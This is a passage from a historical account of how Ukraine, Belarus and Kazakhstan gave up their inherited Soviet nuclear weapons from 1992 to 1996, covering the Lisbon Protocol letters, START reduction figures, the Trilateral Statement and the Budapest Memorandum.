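Kravchuk's letter, dated 7 May 1992, is the most detailed. Ukraine promises to be non-nuclear and to eliminate all nuclear weapons on its territory, including strategic ones, within the seven years that START allowed for reductions. Kravchuk also emphasises Ukraine's right to "control over the non-use" of the weapons, a right its parliament had claimed in a resolution on 9 April. He says Ukraine "will take into account its national security interests" in carrying out the promise and will consult the other parties if questions arise. He also asks for international supervision so that nobody can turn the dismantled warheads into new weapons or export their contents.

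The US government did not regard these additions as conditions. It read the sentence about national security as requiring Ukraine to consult but not excusing it from disarming, and it took the request for supervision as a wish. Elimination could also mean moving a missile to Russia, and American officials expected all the warheads to go there.

Kravchuk's letter also refers to Ukraine's "relevant agreements", which included the Minsk agreement, in which Ukraine had promised to have the weapons dismantled by the end of 1994. American officials wanted Ukraine to meet that deadline, but the United States was not a party to the Minsk agreement. In the letter, Kravchuk added a separate promise to the United States, covering the same weapons but with a later deadline.

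In Nazarbayev's letter of 19 May, Kazakhstan guaranteed the elimination of all nuclear weapons on its territory, including strategic ones, over seven years. The letter contains no other obligation and does not mention security interests or supervision. This was Kazakhstan's first written promise to give up its strategic weapons, as the Alma-Ata and Minsk agreements had not required it to do so.

In his letter of 20 May, the Belarusian leader Stanislav Shushkevich guaranteed that Belarus would eliminate its strategic weapons within seven years "on condition that the Russian Federation will be prepared to receive" them. The other two letters contain no such condition. The condition suited Belarus because its only strategic weapons were road-mobile missiles, which Russia could take over intact. As worded, however, it would have released Belarus from the promise if Russia had refused the weapons.

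Shushkevich also wrote that Belarus "will be able to assume" its obligations, which is weaker than Kravchuk's "shall assume". The United States wanted this clarified before signing. The Belarusian delegation confirmed in Lisbon that the commitment was binding, and Secretary Baker stated formally that the United States was signing on the basis that all three letters were binding.

Even so, the letters would be binding only if START was ratified. The three states also received no new American security guarantee in return. The United States had promised in 1968 to seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if anyone attacked a non-nuclear NPT member with nuclear weapons, or threatened to. American officials now said this promise would cover the three states once they had joined the treaty.

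In Lisbon, the five governments disagreed about who owned the weapons in the meantime. Kozyrev attached a statement that Russia regarded Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as non-nuclear states from the moment of signature. Ukraine denied in a note that Russia had any special status as heir to the Soviet Union. It maintained that, as another heir, it had a legitimate right to possess nuclear weapons and was giving up that right voluntarily.

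### Where the cuts would fall

START set a total for each side but did not specify where the reductions had to take place, which hardly mattered while the Soviet Union was one country. After the break-up, the Protocol applied the Soviet total to all four successors together, without separate quotas. The letters then set the figure for three of them at zero. The result follows from the warhead numbers the Soviet government had declared in September 1990.

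| State | Warheads under START's counting rules, September 1990 | Most it could have after seven years | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 7,327 | 6,000 | 1,327 |
| Ukraine | 1,568 | 0 | 1,568 |
| Kazakhstan | 1,360 | 0 | 1,360 |
| Belarus | 54 | 0 | 54 |
| Total | 10,309 | 6,000 | 4,309 |

The three smaller holders would account for 2,982 of the 4,309 warheads to be cut, or 69 per cent, and Russia's own total would fall by only 18 per cent. The United States had no other state to share its reductions and had to cut its warheads by 43 per cent. It started from 10,563 under the same rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces*. The Association gives the Soviet total as 10,271, which is 38 lower than the sum of the four republics' figures, and does not explain the difference. On that total, the joint reduction is 4,271 and Russia's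 part of it is 1,289.

The four successors' combined reduction is about 42 per cent, well above Atomic Archive's estimate of a quarter. The lower figure is presumably based on the weapons actually on hand, including the bomber weapons that START's counting rules left out.

The calculation also assumes that weapons removed from the three smaller states no longer counted toward the ceiling. This was true of a missile if workers had destroyed its silo, but not if Russia put the missile back into service. The mobile missiles and bombers that Russia took over from Belarus and Kazakhstan counted for 374 warheads in the 1990 data. To keep them all and stay within the ceiling, Russia would have had to cut 1,701 warheads elsewhere in its forces instead of 1,327. The British defence file noted in 1992 that the parties still needed to clarify whether Russia would destroy or redeploy the systems it received.

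The former Soviet parties kept a combined count of their strategic arms for as long as the treaty lasted. The Federation of American Scientists' *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1999) adds Russia's 6,578 warheads to 784 for Ukraine and lists the sum, 7,362, under "Total, Former USSR Parties". Ukraine had sent its last warhead to Russia in June 1996, but the 784 still counted because START attributed warheads to each missile or bomber until it was destroyed, even if the warheads had been moved elsewhere.

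Russia's compliance therefore depended partly on how quickly Ukraine dismantled its silos and bombers. In July 2001, five months before the deadline, Russia had 5,858 accountable warheads and Ukraine had 130, which together put them 12 below the joint ceiling. Ukraine destroyed its last SS-24 silo on 30 October, as the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine Meets START I Obligations* (2001) reports. Belarus and Kazakhstan had met their obligations in late 1996.

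The January 2009 edition of *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* still had the joint column, although all 3,909 warheads in it were by then Russia's. START expired that December. New START, which replaced it in 2010, had only the United States and Russia as parties, as Washington had originally wanted for START. In its preamble, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the two countries express appreciation for the contribution of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to disarmament "as non-nuclear-weapon states".

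### Two and a half years of ratification

Each parliament had to approve START and the Protocol, and three of the five states also had to join the NPT. The dates below come mainly from a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (1995).

| State | Legislature approves START | Joins the NPT as a non-nuclear state |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 2 July 1992 | 14 February 1994 |
| United States | 1 October 1992 | Not applicable |
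| Russia | 4 November 1992, with a condition | Not applicable |
| Belarus | 4 February 1993 | 22 July 1993 |
| Ukraine | 18 November 1993, with conditions that it withdrew on 3 February 1994 | 5 December 1994 |

The American and Russian legislatures tried to stop the three smaller states from taking the benefits of START without disarming. The US Senate, which approved the treaty 93 to 6, specified that the leaders' letters had the same legal force as the treaty. The Russian parliament went further, barring Russia from exchanging ratification documents until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had all joined the NPT.

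The Protocol had made START depend on ratification by five states. Russia's condition also required three of them to join the NPT, and Ukraine was the last to do so. In *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994*, Skootsky attributes Ukraine's delay to disputes over compensation for the weapons, security guarantees and help with the cost of disarmament. The Protocol and letters had settled none of these. Ukraine joined the NPT in Budapest on 5 December 1994. The five states exchanged their ratification documents there the same day, and START entered into force.

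The delay hurt everyone, because at the end of 1993, as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) noted, no binding agreement in force anywhere limited strategic offensive nuclear weapons. The delay also moved the deadline in the letters, because the seven years ran from START's entry into force. A promise that might have fallen due in 1999 fell due in December 2001. But Russia's condition gave Ukraine's partners a strong reason to keep negotiating until Ukraine joined the NPT, and Ukraine could not become a party to START in force without doing so.

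### How the successors shared other Soviet obligations

The Soviet Union's successors used different methods for its other obligations. The simplest was to let Russia replace the Soviet Union entirely. Russia took over the Soviet permanent seat on the UN Security Council with the endorsement the Commonwealth's members had given at Alma-Ata. On 13 January 1992 its foreign ministry sent a note asking other governments to consider Russia the party to all treaties in force "in place of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics". Budjeryn finds that nobody contested Russia's place on the Council or among the NPT's nuclear-weapon states. The United States accepted Russia as the Soviet Union's replacement in the NPT at a meeting in Vienna on 27 February.

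A note of this kind cannot bind other governments by itself, so the method depended on those governments accepting it and on the other successor states not making competing claims. It also depended on the kind of obligation. The Security Council seat could not be divided, and Russia could occupy it without anyone's help. Russia could not carry out START alone, because some of the missiles were in other successor states. The Russian note did not cover START anyway, because the treaty was not yet in force.

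The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, was closer to START. The United States treated all twelve non-Baltic republics as successors to it. Six had sites that inspectors could visit, and four (Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan) took an active part. The parties needed no new round of ratifications, partly because the treaty was already in force and both sides had finished destroying the missiles in 1991. The successors only had to refrain from building new ones and open former sites to inspectors, and a state could do both without seeming to claim nuclear status. The arrangement lasted until the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, citing a violation by Russia, as the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2020) records.

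Joint succession did not work for the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. Some of the Soviet radars and test facilities it covered were outside Russia. In September 1997 the United States signed a memorandum with the same four successors, under which they would jointly hold the Soviet Union's rights and limits, such as a limit of one missile-defence site between them. President Clinton never submitted the memorandum to the Senate, where opponents of the treaty argued that it had lapsed when the Soviet Union ended. The memorandum never took effect, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. Joint succession needed the consent of the United States as well as agreement among the successors.

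The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) set ceilings on tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Bartholomew had told the new states in January 1992 that for this treaty they need not follow the approach proposed for START and should divide the Soviet forces among themselves. They did so at Tashkent on 15 May, eight days before the Lisbon signing. Russia received 6,400 of the 13,150 tanks allowed to the Soviet Union, Ukraine 4,080 and Belarus 1,800, and most of the rest went to Moldova and the three Caucasian republics. The treaty's other members accepted the division in Oslo in June. The Baltic states took no share because they regarded themselves as formerly occupied countries, not successors of the Soviet Union.

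Quotas were possible for tanks because tanks are easy to count and any state may lawfully own them. The successors still had to bargain over the shares, and the other members had to accept a treaty with more parties. Quotas would have been disastrous for START, because giving Ukraine a share of the nuclear warheads would have recognised it as a nuclear power. The Protocol therefore sets a joint ceiling, and the letters commit Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to having no nuclear weapons.

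In October 1991 eight of the republics agreed with Western creditors to be jointly and severally liable for the Soviet Union's foreign debt, meaning that a creditor could demand the whole amount from any of them. A treaty in December then set each republic's share of both debts and assets, with 61.34 per cent for Russia and 16.37 per cent for Ukraine. Joint liability protected the creditors only as long as at least one republic could pay, and most of the new states had little foreign currency. Russia therefore offered to take over all of the debt in return for all of the Soviet Union's property abroad, an arrangement that became known as the "zero option".

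Most of the republics accepted the exchange, and in April 1993 Russia declared itself solely responsible to the creditors. The exchange required one heir with enough income to carry the whole debt, creditors willing to deal with that heir alone, and other heirs willing to give up their claims to embassies, gold and foreign accounts. Ukraine's government signed such an agreement in December 1994, but its parliament never ratified it, and Ukraine continued to claim a share of the assets.

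## How Ukraine claimed its inherited weapons and then gave them up, 1992 to 1996

Ukraine claimed the warheads on its soil as part of its share of Soviet property. This was a change from July 1990, when Ukraine was still a Soviet republic and its parliament announced that the country intended to become a neutral state that would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. Parliament reaffirmed this intention on 24 October 1991, two months after it declared independence.

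### Why Ukraine changed its position

Ukraine made the early declarations for two reasons. The 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear, and the weapons tied the country to Moscow's chain of command. Sinovets and Budjeryn quote Volodymyr Vassylenko, the diplomat who wrote the non-nuclear clause: "By being a nuclear power we could not have full independence."

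In September 1991, weeks after independence, Vyacheslav Chornovil, leader of the opposition party Rukh, called Ukraine "the rightful heir" to Soviet resources on its territory, including nuclear weapons. He still wanted to eliminate the weapons, but under treaties with the nuclear states, whereas the Soviet army was then simply taking tactical warheads away.

Disputes with Russia in early 1992 won this view more support. The Soviet government had transferred Crimea from Russia to Ukraine in 1954, and the Black Sea Fleet was based there, at Sevastopol. In January 1992 Vladimir Lukin, who chaired the Russian parliament's foreign affairs committee, suggested in a letter that Russia could reopen the question of Crimea to make Ukraine give up the fleet. A Moscow newspaper printed the letter. In February crews flew six bombers from a Ukrainian base to Russia and never brought them back. In early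 April Russia's vice-president went to Sevastopol and spoke in favour of Crimea's secession, and days later Yeltsin decreed that the whole fleet was Russian.

Kravchuk stopped the shipments of tactical nuclear weapons during these disputes. He announced the halt in March, although Sinovets and Budjeryn date its start to 23 February. On 9 April parliament endorsed the halt and for the first time made security guarantees a condition of disarmament.

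On 2 April Kravchuk's Defence Council met the country's leading nuclear scientists and missile designers, who said that Ukraine could not safely dismantle its strategic missiles by the end of 1994, the deadline it had agreed to at Minsk. They wanted to take the warheads apart in Ukraine and use the uranium in its own power stations. The main account of this meeting comes from Yuriy Kostenko, the environment minister, who attended it and later argued for slow disarmament.

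An earlier meeting had discouraged the idea of an independent arsenal. According to Pifer's *The Trilateral Process* (2011), senior officers of the missile army in Ukraine spent a day explaining to foreign and defence officials what such a force would need. They said the warheads would last no more than 10 to 15 years, Ukraine had no test site, and the force would cost billions of dollars, if not tens of billions. The government never mentioned this review in public. Pifer, who served on the American negotiating team, suspects that disclosing it would have weakened Ukraine's bargaining position.

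The government therefore accepted early that it would give up the weapons. It wanted to know what would protect Ukraine afterwards, who would pay for the uranium in the warheads, who would pay to destroy the missiles and silos, and where and how the weapons would be dismantled.

### An owner that would not use its weapons

Ukraine claimed legal ownership of the Soviet weapons in Ukraine. It argued that the Soviet Union had ended, that the republics were equal successors to it, and that each successor owned the Soviet assets on its territory, as Ukraine's parliament had declared in a law of September 1991.

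The first step conflicted with Russia's status as continuator of the Soviet Union. The second went further than the rules of the 1983 Vienna Convention, which would have given Ukraine the silos but only a share of the warheads.

On 11 December 1992 the foreign ministry set out Ukraine's claim in a memorandum to the embassies in Kiev. The ministry argued that Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine all had "undeniable rights" to become nuclear states and had chosen to place their forces under the Commonwealth. Ukraine still intended to disarm, but it asserted a right to own "all components of nuclear warheads" on its territory. According to Dubinin's *Ukraine's Nuclear Ambitions* (2018), a memoir by Russia's chief negotiator, the ministry chose this phrase to avoid the NPT's terms, "nuclear weapons" and "nuclear explosive devices", because a state that possesses those is a nuclear power.

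In April 1993, 162 of the 450 members of Ukraine's parliament signed a statement that called the country a nuclear state. They argued that START required Ukraine to eliminate missiles, bombers and warheads, and that it could hardly take on that duty for weapons it did not own. American lawyers had already concluded, however, that a host state could be a party to START without owning or controlling the weapons on its soil.

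Parliament made the claim official on 2 July 1993, when it adopted a foreign-policy doctrine by 226 votes to 15. According to the doctrine, Ukraine had become the owner of nuclear weapons "for historical reasons" but would not use them. Many people in Moscow and Washington thought this came close to declaring Ukraine a nuclear-weapon state. Sinovets and Budjeryn disagree, finding that Ukraine never declared itself one.

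Ukrainian politicians meant different things by ownership. Kravchuk and the foreign ministry took it to mean that Ukraine had the right to demand payment and security guarantees. Kostenko considered Ukraine a nuclear state in law and in fact, and wanted to keep its 46 SS-24 missiles until they wore out. Volodymyr Tolubko, a former missile division commander, wanted to keep them as a deterrent and operate them jointly with Russia. The foreign ministry opposed Tolubko's plan because it would have required a military alliance with the country Ukraine most feared.

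Kravchuk and Kostenko later maintained that the government never seriously considered taking independent control of the weapons, and the former chief of the general staff recalled no order to plan for it. All three had reason to describe Ukraine's intentions as peaceful. In mid-1993, Ukraine's space agency studied whether the country could build its own missile guidance, a uranium enrichment plant and a warhead factory. The agency's former director recalled a cost estimate of $3 billion. Sinovets and Budjeryn found no sign that the project went beyond studies.

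### How Russia and the United States replied

Russia based its objections mainly on the NPT. If Ukraine owned nuclear weapons, it could not join the treaty as a non-nuclear state, and the treaty had no procedure for admitting a new nuclear state, even one that was disarming. The treaty also forbade Russia to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or to help a non-nuclear state acquire them. Dubinin told the Ukrainian delegation in January 1993 that Russia therefore could not take part in any change to Ukraine's non-nuclear status. He added that Ukraine was going back on promises it had made within the Commonwealth and at Lisbon.

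Ukraine's defence minister, Kostyantyn Morozov, proposed a special category for a state that temporarily had nuclear weapons, and Prime Minister Leonid Kuchma also described Ukraine as temporarily nuclear. According to the Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb*, Budjeryn treats the NPT's clear definitions as the main obstacle to this claim of temporary ownership in her book *Inheriting the Bomb*.

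Russia was more flexible about everything except the warheads. After the joint command proved unworkable, Russia accepted that the missiles, bombers and silos in Ukraine were in practice Ukrainian property, though Ukraine would still have to eliminate them. Pifer points out that this suited both governments, because Russia avoided the cost of destroying the equipment and Ukraine got tacit recognition that it had inherited something from the Soviet Union.

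American officials tended to agree with Russia about who owned the warheads, but mostly tried to avoid the question. The warheads contained highly enriched uranium, which a processing plant can dilute into low-enriched uranium for power stations. The United States held that Ukraine had a right to the value of that uranium, whoever owned the warheads. This allowed Ukraine to receive payment as an owner would, without anyone recognising it as a nuclear power.

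In February 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads and sell it to the United States as reactor fuel. American officials soon told Russia that the deal could go ahead only if Ukraine received fair compensation.

### The failed Massandra agreement

At first, Russia and Ukraine negotiated alone. Kostenko, who led the Ukrainian side, opened the talks near Kiev on 26 January 1993 by stating that Ukraine had a right to own the warheads and had not decided where to dismantle them. Dubinin rejected the ownership claim. He offered reactor fuel equivalent to the fissile material in the warheads, minus Russia's costs, if Ukraine sent all of them to Russia. Ukraine's experts lacked the data to work out how much fuel would be fair.

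Russia and Ukraine depended on each other for missile maintenance, because Russian factories had built Ukraine's SS-19s and Ukrainian factories had built the SS-18s and SS-24s in Russia's forces. Their missile engineers quickly drafted an agreement to service each other's missiles, but Ukraine's government would not sign it. When Russia proposed a separate agreement on warhead safety, the Ukrainian delegation asked Russia to recognise Ukraine's ownership of the warheads in the text.

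Dubinin returned to Kiev in August and, in two days, agreed on three drafts with the Ukrainians. Ukraine would send all the warheads to Russia and receive fuel in return. The drafts no longer mentioned ownership, and only the timetable still had to be settled.

American, Russian and Ukrainian diplomats then held their first three-way meeting, in London. Ukraine also asked for payment for the tactical warheads, which it had given up in 1992 without an agreement on compensation. Russia refused to supply fuel in exchange for those. Strobe Talbott, the senior American at the meeting, later suggested that Russia cancel some of the $1.5 to $2 billion that Ukraine owed it for natural gas, since Russia was unlikely to collect the money.

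Yeltsin and Kravchuk met at Massandra, in Crimea, on 3 September. They approved the August drafts and agreed that all the warheads would leave within 24 months of Ukraine's ratification of START. Kravchuk also agreed to sell Ukraine's part of the Black Sea Fleet to Russia, which would cancel $2.5 billion in energy debts in return.

The nuclear agreement collapsed over two changes to a one-sentence protocol. Kravchuk's foreign-policy adviser, Anton Buteyko, crossed out the word "all" before the mention of warheads. He also added words after the reference to Ukraine's strategic nuclear forces that limited the promise to forces "falling under the treaty", meaning START. Kravchuk had asserted in July that START did not cover Ukraine's 46 SS-24 missiles, although the Soviet government had listed them in the treaty's data. Each missile carried ten warheads, so on his reading the altered text would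 have let Ukraine keep 460 warheads.

Russia protested and then annulled the protocol. In Dubinin's account, Buteyko made the changes after both prime ministers had signed. Pifer reports that Russian and Ukrainian officials still disagree about whether the text was final at that point. Kravchuk was also under attack from members of Ukraine's parliament who thought he had given up too much for too little.

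Dubinin believed that Russia and Ukraine would have reached agreement if left to themselves. Ukrainian officials thought that talks with Russia alone would fail and wanted the United States involved. After Massandra, the American government agreed that it had to take a larger part.

### Ratification with reservations

American officials became more anxious that autumn when they discovered that only Ukrainian troops were guarding the stored warheads. They had assumed that Russian troops guarded the bunkers, with Ukrainians outside. Russian officers confirmed that the guards were all Ukrainian but seemed unworried, partly because they had served beside the same men in the Soviet forces. They had also removed the firing devices from the stored warheads as a precaution.

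On 18 November 1993 Ukraine's parliament approved START and the Lisbon Protocol, with these reservations:

- Ukraine owned the nuclear weapons on its territory.
- It did not accept Article V of the Protocol, the promise to join the NPT as a non-nuclear state.
- START required it to eliminate only 36 per cent of its launchers and 42 per cent of its warheads.
- It would eliminate the rest only in return for security guarantees and financial help.
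- It expected payment for the uranium in the tactical warheads that had left in 1992.

Pifer thinks the percentages came from Ukrainian calculations of the country's share of the cuts under START. The warhead percentage equals the cut the treaty required of the four successor states together, so parliament seems to have assumed that each would cut its forces by the same proportion. Ukraine would have kept about 900 of the 1,568 warheads the treaty attributed to it.

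This reading was possible because the Protocol set no separate quotas. The promise to eliminate every weapon was in Kravchuk's letter to President Bush. When parliament rejected Article V, it also removed the Protocol's strongest support for that promise.

Neither Russia nor the United States accepted the ratification. The Russian government considered the reservations incompatible with the treaty, and President Clinton called Kravchuk to complain. Kravchuk said the next day that Ukraine "must get rid of" the weapons and that he would put START and the NPT before a new parliament. Ukraine also told Washington that it had started removing warheads from some SS-24s, the missiles that opponents of disarmament most wanted to keep. A former Ukrainian diplomat later told Pifer that the resolution had at least laid out what Ukraine needed before it would disarm.

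### The Trilateral Statement of January 1994

In December 1993 Russia's prime minister complained that Ukraine was telling Moscow and Washington different things. American officials therefore flew to Kiev with the Russian deputy foreign minister, Georgiy Mamedov, and all three sides discussed the terms together. They met again in Washington on 3 and 4 January 1994 and settled all but two points.

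Russia wanted a final date for the removal of the warheads. Ukraine was willing to commit to 1 June 1996, but not publicly, because its parliament expected to have the seven years that START allowed. Ukraine still wanted payment for the tactical warheads. Russia was willing to cancel debt in return, but not publicly either, because other former republics might then ask for the same. The Americans proposed that the presidents put both promises in private letters.

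Kravchuk and Yeltsin both had doubts at the last minute. Clinton stopped in Kiev on 12 January and warned Kravchuk that backing out would seriously damage relations with the United States. The next evening he had to dissuade Yeltsin from reopening the text. The three presidents signed the Trilateral Statement and its annex in Moscow on 14 January.

| Party | In the statement and annex | In the private letters |
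|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Send at least 200 missile warheads to Russia within ten months, and the rest "in the shortest possible time". Remove the warheads from all SS-24s within ten months. Eliminate all nuclear weapons on its territory within START's seven years. Join the NPT as a non-nuclear state. | Send all warheads to Russia by 1 June 1996. |
| Russia | Supply reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium within ten months, and more as the remaining warheads arrive. Service the warheads and let Ukrainians monitor their dismantling. Give security assurances once Ukraine joins the NPT and START is in force. | Compensate Ukraine for the uranium in the tactical warheads, and settle the amount within four months. |
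| United States | Advance Russia $60 million. Give Ukraine at least $175 million towards dismantling. Give the same security assurances as Russia. | Acknowledge the other two letters. |

Britain did not sign the statement, but it told the others that it would give Ukraine the same assurances.

State Department lawyers called the document a "statement" because an "agreement" might have seemed legally binding and required the Senate's approval. The important promises were therefore political, and two of them were secret. Ukraine and Russia had to rely on the arrangement for carrying out these promises.

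Ukraine's parliament withdrew its reservations on 3 February, by 260 votes to 3. It still did not approve accession to the NPT, which Russia required before it would let START enter into force.

### Joining the NPT and the Budapest Memorandum

Kuchma defeated Kravchuk in the July 1994 presidential election and then tried to persuade parliament to join the NPT. He told its members that a complete nuclear weapons industry would cost $160 to $200 billion over ten years. This was more than fifty times the space agency's estimate, but that estimate covered much less, and Kuchma had an incentive to cite a high figure because he needed parliament's votes. On 16 November parliament approved accession by 301 votes to 8, but the law again described Ukraine as the owner of the weapons it had inherited.

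The United States, Russia and Britain were the NPT's depositaries, the governments that receive new members' documents. American and British lawyers thought that a depositary could interpret the ambiguous law as accession by a non-nuclear state, but Russia refused to accept that interpretation. Nobody expected the Ukrainian parliament to vote again, so American officials suggested that Kuchma hand over the law with a diplomatic note stating that Ukraine was joining as a non-nuclear state. The negotiators agreed on the note's wording only hours before the ceremony in Budapest on 5 December. The note allowed Ukraine to join without parliament withdrawing its claim to own the weapons or the other governments accepting that claim.

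Kuchma handed over the documents at the ceremony, and the leaders of the United States, Russia, Britain and Ukraine then signed the Budapest Memorandum. In its first five paragraphs the United States, Russia and Britain reaffirm that they will:

1. respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
2. refrain from the threat or use of force against its territorial integrity or political independence, and never use their weapons against it except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter;
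3. refrain from economic coercion aimed at subordinating Ukraine's sovereign rights to their own interests;
4. seek immediate action by the UN Security Council to help Ukraine if it becomes the victim of aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used", or faces the threat of it;
5. not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it attacks them, their forces or their allies together with a nuclear-armed state.

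In the sixth paragraph, all four countries promise to consult if a question arises about these commitments. This is Ukraine's only promise in the numbered paragraphs, but the preamble notes its commitment to eliminate all nuclear weapons from its territory within a specified period.

Most of these commitments restated existing policy. The first and third paragraphs repeat principles of the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 declaration on security in Europe, and the fourth and fifth repeat assurances the three powers had given non-nuclear NPT members in general. In 1992, James Baker, President Bush's secretary of state, had agreed to discuss assurances only if they contained no new obligations. The Trilateral Statement had not included the duty to consult, which Ukraine valued as a way to raise disputes.

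None of the signatories promises to defend Ukraine. The fourth paragraph applies only to nuclear attacks and threats, and it relies on a Security Council where Russia has a veto. Ukraine's deputy foreign minister, Borys Tarasyuk, had proposed a treaty on security guarantees in July 1993, but American officials firmly rejected it. They used "guarantee" for the kind of binding commitment that the United States gives its NATO allies, and insisted on "assurance" for Ukraine.

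Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for "guarantee" and "assurance." While the delegations were matching the three language versions of the Trilateral Statement in January 1994, the Americans read into the record that the word meant "assurance" in the English sense, and the Ukrainian and Russian delegations confirmed this. Ukraine's negotiators therefore knew they were getting an assurance, even though a Ukrainian reading the translation would find a guarantee.

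Lawyers and historians still disagree about whether the Memorandum is legally binding. According to Pifer, American lawyers worded it to be a political agreement only. Ukraine treated it as a treaty and published it in its official collection of treaties. In an interview with Pankieiev, *Commitments to Ukraine in Budapest Memorandum are legally binding*, Budjeryn also says it is binding. The text partly supports each view. Like a treaty, it takes effect on signature, and its three language versions are equally valid. But the three powers reaffirm a "commitment" in four paragraphs and an "obligation" only in the one on force, which repeats a duty they already had under the UN Charter.

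### Warheads for fuel, 1994 to 1996

The Trilateral Statement left the monthly timetable to Russia and Ukraine. American officials expected to have to broker it, but the two governments settled it themselves in early February 1994. They agreed how many warheads would leave Ukraine each month and how much fuel would arrive, and valued the uranium in the tactical warheads at $400 to $520 million in cancelled debt. Russia also agreed to let Ukrainian experts watch the dismantling, so that Ukraine could check that the warheads did not return to service. Russia's military had hardly ever allowed outsiders to do this. Pifer attributes the quick agreement to Russian experts not wanting to discuss in front of Americans how they took warheads apart. The prime ministers signed the implementing agreement on 10 May.

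The arrangement reduced the need for trust. The first exchange was small, at least 200 warheads for 100 tons of reactor uranium, and both deliveries had the same ten-month deadline. After that, each side could check every month whether the other was on schedule, and stop its own shipments if the other fell behind. If either side had defaulted, the other would have lost a few weeks' deliveries rather than the whole arsenal or the whole payment.

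Russia's atomic energy ministry still had to pay to make the fuel before any warheads arrived, and it was short of funds. The American advance of $60 million covered this expense. The advance cost the United States little because it was an early payment for uranium that Washington had already agreed to buy from Russia.

The first 60 warheads went to Russia in March 1994. Ukraine complained that the fuel was slow to arrive, but some was arriving by April. For more than two years after that, trains carried warheads from the missiles and the bombers' cruise missiles to a dismantling plant in Russia, with brief delays on both sides.

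According to Dubinin, about 2,000 strategic warheads were moved, which is roughly 70 a month. A participant in the negotiations told Pifer that Ukraine had 1,272 missile warheads and 672 cruise missiles when the Soviet Union collapsed, a total close to Dubinin's figure. Sinovets and Budjeryn count 1,068 cruise missiles, so the exact total remains uncertain.

Ukraine had no such arrangement for its tactical warheads. It sent them away in 1992 without an agreement on payment, and got compensation two years later only because it still had strategic warheads to withhold. The security assurances could not be matched to shipments the way fuel deliveries could, because a promise to respect a border has to be kept indefinitely. After the last warhead left, Ukraine would have nothing to withhold if a signatory broke its word, as Russia did in 2014.

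Ukraine used its remaining leverage once more in May 1996, when a dispute over the cancelled debt for the tactical warheads threatened to stop the final shipments. The two governments resolved the dispute, and the last two trains left on 31 May, one day before the deadline in Kravchuk's private letter.

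## How Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up their weapons, and what explains all three cases

Belarus and Kazakhstan disarmed with less argument than Ukraine, but for different reasons. Belarus wanted the weapons gone almost from the start. Kazakhstan claimed to be a nuclear state for the first months of 1992, then dropped the claim within a few weeks.

### Belarus: early renunciation and a late pause

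In July 1990, eleven days after Ukraine's declaration, the Belarusian parliament announced that it aimed to make the republic neutral and its territory a nuclear-free zone. The main reason was the Chernobyl accident. The power station is in Ukraine, about ten kilometres from the border, but the wind carried most of the radioactive cloud over Belarus. Budjeryn reports that the fallout contaminated about a fifth of the country and harmed about a fifth of the population. Stanislav Shushkevich, who led Belarus after independence, was a former nuclear physicist who entered politics by campaigning about the accident.

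Belarus and Ukraine had held their own seats at the United Nations since 1945, and in 1990, while still Soviet republics, they tried to join the NPT. Moscow refused because joining would have required them to accept international inspections. The Belarusian foreign minister, Petr Kravchanka, later proposed a nuclear-free belt across central Europe.

Belarus also had only 81 strategic missiles to give up, each with a single warhead and carried on a road vehicle. De Andreis and Calogero think the missiles' small number and mobility help explain why disarmament started earlier there and went more smoothly. In a 1994 interview that Potter recounts in *Article Review 1142* (2022), Shushkevich said the weapons gave Belarus no useful protection and made it a target.

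Few Belarusian politicians wanted to bargain with Russia. Communists dominated parliament, and many drew little distinction between Belarus and Russia, while nationalists held only about a tenth of the seats. On 20 July 1992 the two governments signed about twenty agreements, which placed the three missile divisions in Belarus under Russian jurisdiction and set a two-year schedule for removing the missiles. The defence minister, Pavel Kazlousky, wanted a political deal with the West first, but he too preferred a common defence with Russia to a separate Belarusian arsenal.

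Belarus's parliament approved START and the NPT on 4 February 1993 without asking for compensation or security guarantees. Shushkevich told the deputies, "We have nothing to do with these weapons." James Goodby, who negotiated American disarmament aid, compared persuading Belarus to "kicking open an open door." The few objections came from members of the old guard, who wanted Russian missiles to stay as a remnant of Soviet unity and a source of great-power protection.

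Belarus's parliament ousted Shushkevich in January 1994, and in July voters elected as president Alexander Lukashenko, who favoured closer ties with Russia. By December, 45 of the 81 missiles had left, and the government was promising to send the rest within a year. But in July 1995, with 18 still in the country, Lukashenko suspended the withdrawal. He called the original decision a political mistake and argued that Belarus and Russia would soon unite anyway. According to the Arms Control Association, he also threatened twice to keep some weapons if NATO placed its own in Poland.

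Shushkevich's letter of May 1992 had covered the possibility that Russia would refuse the missiles, but not that Belarus would change its mind. Russia's defence minister, Pavel Grachev, flew to Minsk in December 1995 to restart the transfers and promised closer defence cooperation. After another delay, the last missiles left in November 1996. Belarus, the first of the three states to join the NPT, was the last to be free of nuclear weapons. In 1995 Russia wanted the missiles back, and its insistence kept Belarus to a promise that the new president regretted. Russia has stationed nuclear weapons in Belarus again since 2023.

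### Kazakhstan: from "temporary nuclear state" to disarmament

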